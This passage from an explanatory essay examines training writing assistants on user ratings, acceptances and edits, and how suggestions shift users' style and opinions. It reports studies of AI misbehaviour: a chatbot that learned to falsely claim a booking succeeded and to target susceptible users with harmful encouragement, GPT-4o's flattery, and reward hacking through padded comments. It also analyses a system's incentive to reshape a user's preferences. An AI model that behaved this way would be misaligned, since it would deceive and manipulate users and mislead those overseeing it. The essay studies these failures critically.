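They also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but it is hard to tell whether the reward does capture what users want. Complaints can expose a broken tool call, but users are much less likely to complain about a fault they enjoy.

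### Rating a whole draft

When software writes the whole email, the developer can ask people which of two drafts they prefer and fit a reward model to their answers, using the preference formula introduced earlier for clips of robots. Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model to produce drafts that score well, with the penalty described earlier for leaving a trusted policy, which here is the starting model:

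$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is a draft, *r̂* is the reward model's score, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. If training makes a draft ten times as likely, its penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. With β at 0.5, that draft has to score about 1.15 points more than one whose probability hasn't changed to get the same reward. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, averaged over the new model's drafts, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model.

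The penalty helps because the reward model is most reliable on text like the drafts that people compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens further from such text, using one reward model as a "gold" judge in place of people and training other reward models to imitate it. As a policy trained to score well with an imitator moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. In this setup, the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it may do little more than stop the policy from moving too far.

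How far is too far depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set a limit *K* on the divergence instead of charging for it. They found that the improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons. If *K* is small, more data doesn't help, and if *K* is large, the data become the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

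Their gold judge was also a language model. Both studies therefore measure how well a reward model can substitute for a given judge, but they don't test whether that judge was a good choice.

### The rater, the sender and the recipient

Suppose a supplier has to tell a customer that an order will be two weeks late. One draft gives the new date in the first line and offers a refund. Another starts with a paragraph about how much the supplier values the customer and doesn't mention the delay until near the end.

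A paid rater with no stake in the order may prefer the second draft because it reads more smoothly. The supplier may prefer it too, because it might avoid an argument. The customer would probably prefer the first, because they have to make new plans. A reward model could learn to predict any of these judgements accurately, so checking its predictions against more ratings from the same people wouldn't help the developer decide whom to ask.

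The sender has the best claim to decide what the email is for, since it goes out in the sender's name. A rater usually doesn't know the facts or the sender's relationship with the recipient. But the recipient has to read the email and may act on it, much as a cyclist shares the risk of a car trip without choosing the route. It seems reasonable to let senders' preferences shape the draft within limits that protect recipients, such as a rule against false claims.

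Recipients rarely rate the emails they get. A developer could measure how quickly they reply instead, but that would favour drafts that sound urgent. Asking the sender is much easier, and Gmail already does this. According to Google's help pages, users of Help me write can mark a draft as a "Good suggestion" or a "Bad suggestion". It is unclear whether Google uses those ratings in a reward.

### A thumbs-up for flattery

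In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained with users' ratings as part of the reward. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

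The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since OpenAI says changes involving memory and newer data may also have contributed.

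Adding a signal to the reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer gets 8 on the primary reward and 5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight *w*, the totals are 8 + 5*w* and 6 + 9*w*. The honest answer has the higher total when *w* is below 0.5, and the flattering one does when *w* is above 0.5, so changing the weight alone can change the model's behaviour.

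OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its tests before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this a mistake and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

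Those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they weren't an independent check on a model trained with the same kind of feedback. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

An email assistant could fail in the same way. A user who is furious with a colleague at midnight may give a thumbs-up to a cutting reply and regret it by morning. Asking for the rating a day later would probably help, but fewer people would answer and the email might already have been sent.

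### A reward for each person

Ratings also differ between people. If 60 per cent of comparisons favour a brisk draft and 40 per cent a warm one, a shared reward model will score the brisk draft higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. Strong training on that reward could give everyone brisk drafts. Personal reward models avoid this by taking information about the user as an input, or by being fitted separately to each user.

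Few people will compare hundreds of drafts to train their email software, so researchers have studied how to learn from the edits people already make. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers three ways to use these edits. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited version as preferable to the original, or use the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

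An earlier study, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), inferred each user's preferences from their edits and tested this on email writing, among other tasks. Its method, CIPHER, reduced the editing needed but fell well short of an ideal comparison method. Both studies used simulated users, and in the earlier one GPT-4 made the edits. A simulated user with a fixed preference is easier to learn from than a person who writes differently to different recipients.

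The amount of editing is also a crude measure of how bad a draft was. The 2024 study counts the fewest changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one token (a word or piece of a word). Correcting "I can come" to "I cannot come" takes one change, while replacing "Best regards" with "Cheers" takes at least two. A penalty based on this count would be larger for the wrong closing than for the wrong answer.

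*PersonaMail* (2026) describes a simpler form of personalisation. The system saves a user's corrections, such as "don't be so sappy" or "remove the pleasantries", and offers them again as buttons. When people reused the system for later emails, they made about a third of their revisions with one click. The user can see each saved preference and decide whether it suits the email, which is harder with a preference learned by a reward model.

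Rewards tailored to one person could make flattery worse, because a model that learns that person's taste may also learn which compliments they like. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Writing down what counts as good

Another option is to write criteria for a good output and have a language model score each output against them. GitHub trains the model behind its next edit suggestions this way. It first trained the model on examples of people editing code, which taught it what good edits look like but couldn't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad. GitHub then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change is to read on screen.

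Written criteria can cover faults that users overlook. For email, they might require that a draft answer every question in the message it replies to, and that the conversation or the sender's files support every factual claim in the draft. The second criterion would penalise the invented check with the finance team even if the sender accepted and sent the sentence. Developers and users can also argue about a written criterion more easily than about a reward model's score.

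But a list of criteria covers only the faults somebody has thought of, so GitHub regularly studies its model's output for new kinds of unhelpful edit and updates them. In GitHub's separate work on code completion, an early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overly long completions padded with comments, which are notes that don't affect how a program runs. GitHub called this reward hacking and added a penalty for unnecessary comments. An email model graded on politeness might similarly pad its drafts with thanks and apologies.

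People also disagree about the criteria. Some programmers told GitHub that its edit suggestions appeared too eagerly, while others wanted them immediately and all the time. A company can let each user decide how often suggestions appear, which in effect lets them set the penalty for a rejection. It could also let senders choose the tone and length of their drafts. It shouldn't let them switch off the check for false claims, because those claims would mislead the recipient.

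## Suggestions that change what people write

Using acceptances, ratings and edits as a reward assumes that they show what the writer wants, and that the writer would want the same things without the assistant. But seeing a phrase every day may make the writer more likely to use it. A rising acceptance rate could then mean that the assistant has learned the writer's preferences or that its suggestions have changed them.

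Suppose a woman writes 100 emails a month and wants to open 20 of them with "I hope you're well". The assistant can tell which 20, but it can't guess the openings she makes up for the rest. With the simplified reward that Jain described for Cursor, 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, offering the phrase only in those 20 emails earns 15 points a month. Offering it in all 100 loses 5 points in the first month. But suppose that seeing the phrase constantly makes her want it in ten more emails each month:

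| Month | Emails in which she wants the phrase | Running total, always offered | Running total, offered only in the original 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 70 | 120 | 90 |

Training that added up the reward over six months would favour offering the phrase every time, and by the end the woman might well say she likes it.

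### Effects on style and relationships

There is good evidence that suggestions affect what people write. In the image-caption experiment mentioned earlier, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that people who had suggestions wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. A developer who measures how often the model's predictions match the final text would see this as an improvement in the model, even if the model hadn't changed.

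In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw short suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers didn't ask the model for American suggestions, but the first food it offered the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

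The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Most of the influence seemed to be towards the American style. With suggestions, Indians moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided style, while Americans moved 0.12 closer to the Indians' unaided style.

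The effect was clearest in the leave requests, which contained few obvious cultural references. A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written the email 82.9 per cent of the time without suggestions, but 60 per cent of the time with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 36 of the 65 people who had suggestions, or 55 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because the classifier had only 118 emails, but the drop is large. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

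Indian writers accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19 per cent for Americans, but they changed suggestions in more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted. The assistant therefore served the Indians better by acceptance rate but worse by the other two measures. Some of them may have welcomed the American style, especially if they wrote to American colleagues, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether writers preferred a suggestion or just found it easier to go along with it.

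Suggestions can also affect how correspondents see each other. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on suggested replies. Using the replies made conversations faster and more positive in tone, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. However, people thought less of a partner they suspected of using suggested replies. A reward for accepted suggestions measures neither effect, because both depend on the recipient.

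*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) also considers how readers are affected. It examines whether developers can reduce undesirable distortions without making people like the assistance less. If they can't, training on users' preferences would tend to preserve the distortions.

### Effects on opinion

Suggestions can influence opinions as well as style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an assistant based on GPT-3 that had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or that it is bad.

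Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. Stated opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The effect on the posts was larger, at about 0.5.

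Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the effect on the posts was largest among those who wrote fastest. But posts by people who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant opposed their view, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

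The slant was probably much stronger than an ordinary assistant's. With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion if the writer argued firmly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They surveyed people in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the change of opinion lasts.

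*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by a team led by Cornell University researchers, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text, so part of the effect seems to come from people including the views in their own writing. Reading the suggestions may also shift attitudes by itself, because Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports a shift even among people who used none of the suggested text.

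Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to change the economic views of 2,144 Americans, and it was less persuasive to people who had read that it was biased against their party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's mistakes when classifying tissue samples. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that disclosing that an AI wrote a message didn't make it less persuasive.

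A warning may help more when people know they are in an argument or have something specific to check. Someone in the middle of a sentence has less reason to stop and examine each suggestion. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies differ in many ways, but developers shouldn't assume that a notice about bias will solve the problem.

None of these writing experiments trained the assistant on writers' reactions. Jakesch and colleagues created the slant with a prompt, and the Cornell team also introduced its bias deliberately. Agarwal and colleagues used a neutral prompt, so the Western slant came from GPT-4o itself. A model can have a slant that the developer building a product with it never chose. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues for detecting such slants. The experiments show that suggestions influence writers, but they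 don't show that rewarding acceptance would train a model to use that influence.

### When influencing the user pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when a reward creates such an incentive. In their model, a person has a changeable state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*_θ, so the same event can score well under one and badly under another. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

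In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he loses 100 points at the first step but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he gains 100 points each time he sees more. Suppose the system maximises his reward as he judges it at each moment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps it scores 100, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues say that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time use roughly this objective.

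They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the system can permanently change one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. Similarly, in the email example, if the woman's habits stop changing at 70 emails, always offering the phrase then earns 45 points a month, compared with 15 for the assistant that leaves her habits alone. The six months in the table are long enough for this difference to make up for the early losses.

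A short horizon removes this incentive. Jain's simplified reward scores each suggestion separately, so offering the phrase in the first month would only lose points. But some influence is immediate. A confident suggestion might change what a writer wants to say just before she presses Tab, and she would then accept it. Short horizons can also leave out harms that appear later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system trained with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it.

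A writer's style could also drift even if the model isn't rewarded for influencing her. If suggestions make a phrase more common in people's emails, a model later trained to predict those emails will give the phrase a higher probability and suggest it more often. Shortening the horizon wouldn't prevent this, because the model is only imitating text that earlier suggestions helped to produce.

### Training on simulated users

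*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a chatbot on ratings from people it can influence. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

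Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. They then had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

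The smoking example is the closest to the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, because the chatbot earned a better rating by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is also one of the least realistic, because they designed the simulation so that users would enjoy the harmful choice.

They also simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with the others. To see why, suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving it to everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 points, while giving it only to susceptible users averages +0.02. The gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty for targeting those users, and a developer who looked only at average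 ratings would hardly notice the change.

The chatbot could target people because the conversation contained information about them. Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. An email assistant with access to years of somebody's messages would have far more information than this chatbot did. This seems a good reason to be careful about personalising an assistant that is rewarded for its user's approval.

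Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about the booking, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from making one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and none of them used the conversations in which the chatbot had learned to behave badly.

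The main objection is that no real users took part. Researchers chose which simulated users would reward manipulation, so the experiments don't measure how often or how strongly real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues reply that training can produce a model that finds and exploits such users even when they are a small minority. They also point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human judgements can produce models that mislead people about whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's later problem with flattery in GPT-4o makes the milder results more believable, but it doesn't show that targeted manipulation occurs in deployed products.

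In exploratory tests, Williams and colleagues didn't see significantly more harmful behaviour in conversations of up to ten steps than in those of one or two, even though longer conversations give a chatbot more time to influence people. Training over longer conversations was unstable, so this is only weak evidence that they are safe.

### Whose wishes should count

If the assistant can change what a writer wants, the designer has to choose which of her wishes to use when judging it. Three candidates are her wishes at the start, her wishes at the end, and the wishes she would have had if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues write the corresponding totals as

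$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0},\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H},\qquad \sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta$$

Here θ₀ and θ_*H* are her states of mind at the start and end, and π_noop is the policy of never intervening. Each *R* is the reward for the step at time *t*.

Judging the assistant by the user's earlier wishes would prevent it from getting credit for making her like "I hope you're well". The strongest objection is that people often change their minds for good reasons. A new employee may want very formal emails in her first week and a warmer style once she knows her colleagues. An assistant that still followed her first instructions would keep suggesting formal wording. Asking her again from time to time might not help if those suggestions had kept her used to the formal style.

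This standard can also leave someone unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep writing poetry, however miserable he became.

Her later wishes may be better informed. Someone writing in a second language might learn from suggestions how to decline an invitation politely, and later be glad of it. But judging by later wishes gives the assistant credit for any change that makes her easier to please. The woman who has come to like the stock phrase would approve of having been influenced, and so would Bob once he believed the conspiracy theories. Later approval is therefore a poor defence of influence that the person would have rejected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues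 think that chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, because raters judge an answer after its wording may already have persuaded them.

Judging by the wishes she would have had without the assistant partly avoids both problems. It lets her change her mind, but doesn't count changes that the assistant caused. The strongest objection is that this also excludes good changes. The preferences the second-language writer formed by learning from the suggestions wouldn't count, even if she used the assistant to learn. The standard is also hard to apply. As with measuring the time saved, hiding suggestions from a random group of users would show only an average, and that group would still receive emails written with other people's assistants.

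A more cautious option is to require that every version of the person prefer the assistant's behaviour to no action. Offering "I hope you're well" only in the original 20 emails could meet this requirement, since the woman wanted the phrase there both before and after her habits changed. Offering it in all 100 would fail, because she would have found that a nuisance at the start. However, one version's objection can rule out a useful change. If the second-language writer at first found the unfamiliar phrases irritating, the assistant couldn't offer them, even if she would later have been grateful.
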